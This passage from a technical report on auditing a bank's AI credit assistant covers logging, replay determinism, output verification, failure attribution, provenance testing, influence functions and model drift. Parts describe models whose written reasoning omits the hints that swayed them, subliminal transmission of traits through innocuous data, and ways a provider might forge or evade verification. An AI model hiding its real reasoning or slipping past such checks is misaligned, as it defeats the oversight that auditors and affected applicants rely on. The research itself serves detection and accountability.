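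Ruling out an omission requires a record that neither the assistant nor the team running it controls. At the bank, a separate database team could keep a list of stored scores. It is easier to disprove the claim that every score was approved, because one score missing from a complete list of approvals is enough. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 omitted or invented entries, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

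Some designs try to make omissions visible. *HANSARD* (2026) places independent recorders at points such as model calls and tool calls and numbers their entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. This reveals omissions only in the channels the recorders cover. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach it.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working recorder that typically delays each action by less than 1.3 milliseconds. The recorder protects the log against a misbehaving agent, but not against someone with full control of the machine, who could rebuild the log from scratch. The bank has that control over its own computers, so a regulator who suspected the bank would still need a record kept outside the bank's control.

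### When a log does not answer the legal question

A complete and unaltered log may still omit the facts that a legal finding depends on. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. Answering such a question requires a record that identifies the legally relevant category of each event and how the events are related.

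One of Janssen's examples involves two agents in the same company. One reads confidential information about a deal, and the other sends messages to the trading desk. Each has permission for what it does, and the company's information barrier fails only if something the first agent read reaches the traders through the second. A log of the two actions can show whether this happened only if it also records where the content of the message came from.

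Suppose the bank's log shows a score at 10:42 and a refusal letter at 10:45. A loan officer could have intervened only if one was on duty with the authority and time to override the score. The log may satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 and still provide no evidence of the human oversight that Article 14 separately requires. The log need not include the officer's authority and availability if staff rotas or access records can supply them, but someone has to keep those records too.

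In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result. If checking a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events it contains. They concede that the result is not deep, but it is useful because a vendor could list the questions an authority is likely to ask and check for missing fields before releasing the product.

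Janssen claims only that these features are necessary, since a log could contain every label and still be false. A planned experiment would give three groups of experts increasingly detailed records and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but Janssen has not yet reported results. The criterion also excludes discrimination, because that usually depends on a pattern across many decisions. This is a serious gap for a credit assistant, whose most likely serious incident is discrimination.

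### When several agents share a decision

The credit assistant uses one model and a few tools. A more complex version might have one agent divide each application among others that check identity, income and possible fraud. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five layers in such systems: the person making the request, the company running the system, the agent planning the work, the agents helping it, and the tools. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to another, which calls an outside service through third-party software. The log records only that call, so an investigator cannot see who started the task.

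*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that no single log captures the whole decision in a multi-agent system. Each agent keeps its own records in its own format, often without a shared identifier, and the instructions that authorised an action may disappear when the task ends. Solozobov rates five of the six kinds of evidence needed to reconstruct a decision as available by design in systems that follow fixed rules, but none as available by design in multi-agent systems.

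These ratings are the author's judgments of what each type of system records without extra logging, so better records may be possible. They exclude simpler products with a single agent and a fixed set of tools. The original credit assistant would probably score above zero, although its records are already split between the bank and the model provider.

Solozobov proposes that every agent record its task, the limits on its authority and the identifier of the agent that delegated the work. A separate process would then combine these records and look for gaps. Nobody has implemented the proposal yet, and it requires every company involved to cooperate. A company that rents access to a model usually cannot make the model provider disclose internal records, even if a shared key identifies the relevant ones.

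## Experiments on replaying and explaining logged outputs

The same prompt can produce different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. An investigator who resends one of the credit assistant's old prompts may therefore get a different summary or score, even if the log is accurate and nobody has changed the model.

### Why a rerun can differ

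Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost in the rounding and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of additions for every token, and a different order gives slightly different token scores.

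*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He published by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to batching. Servers process requests from several customers together, and the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. The bank's request shares a batch with whatever other customers happen to send at 10:42. Their text does not leak into the bank's reply, but the size of the batch affects the rounding. The article rejects the explanation engineers often gave, that processor cores finish at unpredictable times, because repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

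To measure the effect, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding differences change the model's choice of token only when two tokens have almost the same score, but a long reply contains many such near-ties, and each can change the rest of the text.

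The remedy is to replace the kernels, the small programs that perform each operation on the chip. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the server ran more slowly. A smaller model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds normally.

### What serving software offers in 2026

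Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes that aim for identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes with two kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. The tests varied the batch, the way the server split up long prompts, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. They also compared processing a finished text all at once with generating it token by token. Each pair of runs was checked for whether the scores of all possible next tokens matched to the last bit.

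| Software and mode | Exact matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Exact matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 of 784 | 78 of 784 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (two kernels) | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 of 784 | 130 of 784 |
| SGLang, deterministic (two kernels) | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 of 784 | 784 of 784 |

A mismatch does not necessarily change the chosen token, so these figures overstate how often the text would differ. Still, switching on a "deterministic" mode is not enough by itself, since the same vLLM setting worked perfectly for one model but failed on most comparisons for another.

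Feeding a logged reply into the model in one go is much faster than generating it again, but the server may then do the arithmetic in a different order. With Gemma on one of the vLLM configurations, the results of the two methods matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons. An investigator who needs an exact match should therefore generate the reply token by token, as the original server did.

Vosti, the team's own serving program, passed every comparison on seven models. Qin and colleagues also proved that its scheduling and memory management cannot affect the token scores, provided that components such as the compiler work as assumed. Vosti completed simulated agent sessions faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones. The guarantee holds for one GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) and a fixed combination of model, software and hardware.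 Large commercial models usually run on many GPUs, which Vosti does not yet support. Qin and colleagues also point out that a consistent program can still be wrong, since one that always returned zero would pass.

If the bank runs its own copy of a model, its vendor could test such a mode on that model and record the setting in the log. If a rerun gave a different result, that would be good evidence that the record is wrong or incomplete. Without the mode, a different result proves little, even if the log contains the seed. Mahale likewise concludes that batch invariance, rather than control of the seed, limits how closely a replay can match the original output.

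For an incident report, the spread of results across many reruns may be more useful than a single rerun. If 100 reruns all gave the applicant a score between 610 and 614, rounding could not explain a refusal for scoring below 650. If the scores ranged from 590 to 670, the outcome was partly a matter of chance, and the report should include that fact. None of these experiments measured how often batching changes a real decision. A model provider's customers cannot control or see the batches their requests join.

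### Checking a reply against the stated model

An investigator may only need to check whether the model named in the log could have generated the logged text, allowing for rounding, rather than reproduce the text exactly.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test of this for software that picks tokens in a particular way. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

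total_i = z_i + T · g_i

Here z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random number that the seed determines. A checker with the same weights and seed can recalculate the totals and find the token that should have won. The test then measures how far the logged token fell short:

margin = total of the checker's token − total of the logged token

Suppose the checker's totals are 2.10 for "stable", 2.08 for "sufficient" and 0.70 for "low". If the log contains "stable", the margin is zero. If it contains "sufficient", the margin is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it contains "low", the margin is 1.40, and a different model, setting or seed becomes much more likely. The checker averages the margins over many tokens before drawing a conclusion.

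In experiments on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had used the stated configuration. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect because they left most tokens the same. For example, detecting lower precision in the model's stored intermediate results typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

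The reply in the bank's sample log entry has 286 tokens, so it could reveal a crude substitution but probably not a small change in settings. To detect a small change, the investigator would have to pool replies from many applications, which is possible only if the bank stored their full text.

Differences in hardware also limit the test. For one of the three models, Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two types of GPU, and the extra variation hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when they used the simple average. They could detect the change when the checker's hardware and software matched the provider's. This is a practical reason to record the hardware and serving software, which the bank's sample entry lists as unknown.

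The team also tested short fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations. These revealed 4-bit compression after only two tokens, but the provider has to save them when it generates the reply. The fingerprints can't prove that the model chose the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and save a valid fingerprint.

A cryptographic proof offers a stronger guarantee. The provider performs extra calculations that let someone else check the result without repeating the whole computation. Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical in 2025, citing a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) describes a newer proof that a model with particular weights produced a given output, bit for bit. The checker recomputes the random draws, confirms that the generated tokens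 are the ones fed back into the model, and rejects a proof for different weights before doing any heavy computation.

These checks could support a statement in an incident report that the named model produced the logged reply. The bank could run the DiFR test itself on a downloaded model, but for a closed model it would need the provider's help, because it doesn't have the weights and usually can't control the seed. Even a perfect match would not explain why the model misread a payslip.

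### Finding the step that went wrong

If the reply is authentic, the investigator still has to find the mistake in the trace of the agent's work, which can run to more than a hundred steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find it by reading the trace. The study collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer research questions. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure.

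The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the traces in three ways: giving it the whole trace, giving it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. The best results, from different methods, were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Giving it the whole trace worked best for naming the agent, but on the shorter traces this method found the step less often than random guessing. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

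Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, gave whole traces from the same collection, Who&When, to three newer models, which on their own found the step with the mistake in only 15% to 18% of cases. The *DeFA* method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows a suspected mistake through the trace. It found the step in 52.7% of cases and the agent that made the mistake in 72.3%.

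More complete records also help locate failures. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the inputs it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures that includes the inputs, the agents' configurations and a copy of the system that can be run again. With complete traces, the paper's method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the configurations.

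That is useful evidence for the dispute over Article 12's open wording. A vendor that stores replies without prompts makes a later investigation considerably harder. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Most of these tests also gave the investigating model the correct answer to the original task, but a loan application may have no agreed correct answer.

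### Why some tests give much better results

A method can score above 90% on one collection of failures and below 30% on another. The main difference between the collections is whether the failures arose naturally or researchers planted them.

Who&When Pro is a larger collection of planted failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators took successful runs, inserted an error at one step and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure without relying on an expert's opinion. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by their words and fragments of words. The program found the exact step in 90.9% of the planted failures but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. Training data may explain some of the gap, since the program had thousands of planted failures to learn from and only about 200 natural ones.

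*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives another reason. In one group of 311 planted failures from a text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in all but one case, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Two models that Xu and Gao trained on these traces scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the later steps also contained reasoning, because the models had learned a side effect of how the researchers planted the errors.

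When failures occur naturally, the step that caused them can't be known for certain. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 such failures from tasks such as programming and travel planning, with an average of 156 steps each. When two computer science graduate students annotated the same trace independently, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts reviewed the disagreements. The best automated method agreed with the final human answer on 24.1% of steps, and with the best of five models it reached 31.5% on a sample of 200. These scores therefore measure agreement with answers that were often disputed at first.

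| Collection | Origin of the failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best of three simple methods, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | DeFA, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Full traces and reruns, 2026 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | Best of six methods, 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 | Planted | DeFA, 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

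The collections also define the decisive step differently. Suppose one agent misreads a payslip and a second agent, assigned to check the figure, misses the error. Who&When and LongRCA define the misreading as the decisive step, while Chen and colleagues define it as the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. The vendor might want to repair both, but an incident report that names only one step should state which definition it used.

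Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong, and can be misleading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. A vendor relying on such a result might correctly blame the retrieval agent for a refusal but fix the wrong search.

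Automated search therefore seems good enough to suggest where to look, but too unreliable to establish a root cause. A vendor with 15 days to report an incident could use it to draw up a shortlist of suspected steps, then change each one and rerun the task from there. The vendor should state in its report which suspicions it tested this way. The experiments also used only tasks known to have failed, so they did not test whether a method would correctly find no mistake in a trace, as an investigator should if a loan refusal was justified. They did not look for discrimination either.

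### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator would want to read it. It also helps models that search for mistakes. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the text-game traces, the accuracy of three commercial models fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. The reasoning may have been unusually revealing because the researchers had planted the error by giving the agent an extra instruction.

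Helpful reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

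Both models are now well out of date, so these percentages do not describe the model behind a credit assistant today. The method is still useful, and a bank could adapt it. It could take 200 old applications, add a note to each saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and run them again. The relevant figure would be:

share acknowledged = switched decisions whose reasoning mentions the note / all switched decisions

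If the note turned 40 approvals into refusals and the reasoning mentioned the note in 10 of them, the share would be 25%. Sampling or batching might have switched some decisions anyway, so the bank should also rerun the files without the note and count how many decisions change.

Such a test covers only the influences someone thinks to plant, so a low share for a manager's note would not show how the model treats an applicant's postcode. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. It may need to write out more of its working when it has to combine income from three payslips, so its reasoning could be a better guide to that part of the task. Outside a test, there is usually no second version of the request to compare with, and a model provider may return only a summary of the reasoning or none.

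An incident report can quote the reasoning as part of what the model produced, but should not treat it as proof of the cause. If the reasoning cites last year's lending policy, the investigator has a good lead and can rerun the step with the current policy. The old policy may still have affected the output even if the reasoning does not mention it. The same caution applies to the applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86. A bank that copied the model's reasoning into its letter might give the applicant a sensible reason that had no effect on the score.

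## Experiments on tracing behaviour to training data and parent models

The model behind the credit assistant may misread payslips because of something it learned in training, before the bank began logging. To trace a mistake back to training, an investigator has to find out what went into the model and then show that it explains the mistake. Researchers can now do the first step quite well for models with public weights. The second is still difficult, even with the weights and all the training data.

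### Records of datasets and parents

Many developers build on datasets and models published by others, often on the hosting site Hugging Face. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets and found that more than 70% had no stated licence on GitHub or Hugging Face. Of the Hugging Face licences that the team re-examined, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The team cut the share of datasets without a licence to 30% by going back to the authors' own statements, which shows that for many datasets the information existed but had been lost as people copied and repackaged the data.

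A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found similar losses further along the chain. It covered 28,724 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, all with permissive licences. These licences require anyone who redistributes the material to keep the copyright notice, which names the source. Only 28% of models trained on a dataset with a proper notice kept that notice, and only 6% of applications kept the notice of the model they used.

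Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models whose developers declare their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that developers do this for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and that it is not known whether these developers are more or less careful than the rest.

Records of parent models are also incomplete. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. Free-text descriptions fill some of the gap. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program that extracted model names from these descriptions found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models, found that descriptions tend to become shorter and more formulaic in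 later generations of a model family.

Even a correctly completed parent field would leave out most of a model's ancestry. Developers also use other models to write, filter and label training data and to rate a new model's answers. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced these links by hand for 15 model families and recorded 2,778, some up to nine steps from the finished model. The map for one family, OLMo 3, has 681 datasets, models and other items. The team stopped whenever it reached a website, a programming interface or another large general model, so the full ancestries are longer.

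Hong and colleagues give an example of why such links matter. They write that, according to Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, the company inadvertently trained an initial version on made-up outputs from Claude 3, and that the new model then produced the same fabrications. The explanation is convincing because Anthropic knew both where the data came from and what was wrong with it.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

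Suppose the bank reads that a popular open model often confuses gross and net pay. It asks the model provider whether the assistant's model was derived from it, and the provider says no. Researchers have developed tests that could check that answer.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to send prompts to the models. It gives a model and its suspected parent the same random fragments of text and counts how often both continue with the same token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also compares the model with control models known not to be its ancestors. If the assistant's model agreed with the suspected parent on 48% of 3,000 prompts and with no control on more than 30%, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

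On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were real. Using more prompts found more true pairs but also produced more false reports, because the test began to flag similar models that were not parent and child. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls drawn at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported pairs were real.

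The test also depends on sending prompts in the same format to both models. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) repeated the test on 770 pairs. In many of them, one model received plain text and the other received prompts in a chat template. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the test detected only 19.4% of related pairs.

Their own test, Stemma, detected 87.8% at the same threshold. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the suspected parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. An unusual shared mistake is much better evidence of a relationship than a shared correct answer, such as the capital of France, which unrelated models can also give. Stemma needs the parent's token scores, but only ordinary replies from the model under suspicion. Neither test has been tried against a provider that deliberately alters its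 model's replies to hide the relationship.

Access to the weights allows stronger tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Training starts from random weights, so unit 17 in one model should resemble unit 17 in another only if both began from the same weights. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether their positions line up. Among 210 pairs of models with the same architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs. It also detected the relationship when one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

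Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which does not change its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that realigns the units first. This second test also reliably separated related from unrelated models, and it works across different architectures, but its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee.

By 2026 such checks no longer required downloading a whole model. Bin Adil and Aamir released a tool that downloads a sample of 100–300 megabytes instead of the 15 gigabytes of a typical model with 7 billion weights. If a model was made by averaging the weights of several others, the tool can also estimate the proportion each contributed. In one case its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. The tool made no errors on its benchmark of 15 real models, but the benchmark included only 107 unrelated pairs, so the true rate of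 false alarms could still be almost 3%.

| Test | Access needed | Related pairs found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Replies from both models and the controls | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported pairs |
| Stemma | Parent's token scores, suspect's replies | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues, same architecture | Weights of both models | 69 of 69 | Set by the tester |
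| modelDNA | Weights of both models | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs |

The bank can't see a closed model's weights, so it would have to use one of the first two tests. A positive result would be a good reason to try the assistant on payslips that the suspected parent model gets wrong, but it would not show that the flaw had survived later training.

Tests on weights can also miss distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student started from its own random weights, Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir likewise say that weights cannot reveal the link. Only the developer's records would reliably show that the student was trained on the teacher's outputs.

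### Estimating the influence of a training example

Knowing a model's sources still leaves open which of them led to a particular output. Influence functions estimate how much the probability of an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more in training:

influence(z, y) = g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is the training example and y is the output. The gradient g(y) lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the logarithm of y's probability, and g(z) is the same list for z. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also makes y more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the effect of changes that would sharply raise the error on the rest of the training data.

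In a toy model with a single weight, if g(y) = 0.4, g(z) = 0.5 and H = 2, the influence is 0.4 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.1. With 1,000 training examples, counting z twice would raise the logarithm of y's probability by 0.1 / 1,000, so the probability would grow by about 0.01%. A large model learns from trillions of tokens, so the effect of one document is usually tiny.

The full calculation is impossible for a large model, because with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as treating each layer separately or ignoring H, and they compress the gradients. They still have to compute a gradient for every training example they want to score. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored about 5 million sentences at a time instead of the whole corpus, and their experiments took 1,730 GPU hours on models that are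 very small by current standards.

The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change in the weights would reduce the error, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. The method needs both the weights and the training data, so neither the vendor nor the bank could apply it to a closed model.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

The obvious way to check an attribution is to remove the examples identified as influential, retrain the model and see whether the output becomes less likely. Removing one example is not enough, since random differences between training runs can easily hide its effect. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples and retrained from scratch, but only for four outputs because retraining is expensive.

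A broader check uses many models trained on random subsets of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used 100 such models, each trained on half the data. For each output, the influence scores are used to predict how the 100 models will rank, and this predicted ranking is compared with the real one. This tests whether the scores are right overall, which is slightly different from testing whether the top-ranked document really mattered. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

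Sindlinger and colleagues designed a way to check influence functions against a known answer. They removed every sentence with a particular grammatical pattern from the training data, or every sentence that supported a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full data had learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and an influence function applied to that model should rank them near the top.

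For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For the pattern in "The boy hurt himself", the best result was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best results were 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

Not all of the missed cases were mistakes. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" lacks the pattern in "The boy hurt himself" but could still help a model learn it. For facts, the model seemed to rely on looser associations. When the researchers traced facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

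The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the facts that its training data supported well. The second model, retrained without the supporting sentences, failed on only 261 of those. It still got the other 400 or so right, perhaps by drawing on related facts or on sentences the filter had missed. An investigator who found a document containing a claim that a model had repeated could therefore be wrong to assume that the model would not have made the claim without it.

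These experiments used small models, each trained only once, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial model. Newer methods may also do better by measuring something different. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures how training examples affect a chosen behaviour instead of the wording of one reply. For the credit assistant, the behaviour could be a tendency to give self-employed applicants lower scores, which is closer to what investigators would need to know in a discrimination inquiry.

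### Finding the same words in the training data

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, built *OLMoTrace* to search trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match a model's output word for word. This is a simpler task than estimating influence and avoids its difficulties.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how software matches a model's output to its training data. The software splits the output into tokens. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest sequence that also appears in the training data, then discards matches that lie inside longer ones. The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus. The software finds a passage by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4 trillion tokens.

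In an example about the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". This shows that those words were in the training data, but not that the model wrote them because of the matching document, since it might have learned the same facts from many others. OLMoTrace does not claim that the matching documents caused the output.

Exact matching also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens but poorly on fragments longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match.

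A match would help the bank if the assistant had quoted an outdated regulation, but not if it had used a phrase like "the applicant's income is sufficient", which must occur in thousands of documents. The tool needs the full training data, so it works only for models whose developers have released that data or for a provider searching its own.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Both methods assume that some training documents visibly resemble the behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which no training document visibly resembles the behaviour.

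*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the subliminal learning procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor the word "cat".

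In the original experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. The teacher's preference for cats amounts to a small shift in how the model computes, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers by making a similar shift, which also gives it the preference. In a student with different starting weights, the change needed to imitate the numbers is generally unrelated to the preference.

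Later work has weakened this condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models and counted a run as a success if the student favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
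| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore makes the effect much stronger in this setting but is not necessary. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token instead of from finished text, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. This may be because the probabilities can include those for the animal's name. Removing the names from the calculation sharply reduced the effect.

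Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect also largely vanished when the standing instructions changed. In one experiment, the student named wolves in 50.4% of replies under the instructions used in training, but in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before any training. However, Tang and colleagues observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same for a stronger version of the technique. The effect therefore does not seem to always require LoRA, but its sensitivity to instructions is a good reason not to assume that every trait will spread this way.

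The preference may not be located in any particular example. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, matching only how often each number occurred. These still produced 40–92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. Someone reading the data would see random numbers, and a search for matching text would find nothing. The useful lineage information here is which model generated the data and what its developer knew about that model's traits.

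These experiments make it unsafe for a provider to argue that a model cannot have learned a bias just because a review of the training text found no sign of it. However, the experiments mostly concerned favourite animals, and no one has shown that a bias against self-employed applicants can be passed on through unrelated data in a commercial credit product.

### How far Annex XI provenance can support a claim about behaviour

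Annex XI requires the technical documentation to include the type and provenance of training data. This information can best support claims about what a model could have learned. If the documented training data end in June 2027, the model cannot have learned a lending rule from January 2028 in training, so the assistant would have to retrieve it. If the provider used no payslips in Portuguese, poor results on Portuguese payslips would be unsurprising, and the vendor would know to test for them.

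An inherited flaw is harder to establish. The documentation would have to name the models that generated, filtered or rated the data, not just give its provenance as "synthetic text". Annex XI does not list such models separately, although an ordinary reading of "provenance" should include the source of generated data. An investigator who knew the name of the earlier model could give both models the same payslips. If they made the same unusual mistakes, inheritance would be a plausible explanation, as with Claude 4. Shared training data could also produce the resemblance, so the provider would ideally retrain the new model without the suspect material.

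Provenance information at this level of detail cannot show that a particular document caused a loan refusal. The annex does not require an index of individual documents, and experiments have produced unreliable attributions even with complete access. A provider could responsibly make such a claim only after a retraining test, which for a large model would usually cost far more than the disputed loan.

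Retraining is much more practical for the bank's own fine-tuning. With 100,000 old loan files, the bank could fine-tune the original model again without the files that predate its current lending policy, repeat this a few times to allow for chance, and compare the scores for the same applicants. A consistent change would be direct evidence that the excluded files affected the scores. This fine-tuning is far too small for Annex XI to apply, so the bank would have to choose to keep the loan files, the starting weights and the training settings.

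## Measuring whether a deployed model has changed

Lineage records describe one version of a model, so they help the bank only while it is still being served that version. The bank can't inspect the model provider's servers, but it can check for changes by repeatedly sending the same questions and comparing the replies. Researchers have done this with hundreds of commercial services, and can now detect very small changes for less than a dollar a year per service. Finding out whether a change made the answers worse costs much more, because someone has to know the right answers.

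### Four kinds of change

If a credit assistant refused 30% of applicants in February and 38% in March, the applicants, the model or the surrounding software may have changed. These rates don't show whether the assistant is now right less often.

| What changed | Example | How the bank could detect it | Right answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users ask | More applicants are self-employed | Compare the applications in each month's log | No |
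| The model version or its settings | An alias now leads to a new version | Send fixed prompts directly to the model | No |
| The surrounding software | The vendor rewrites its standing instructions | Run fixed application files through the whole assistant | No |
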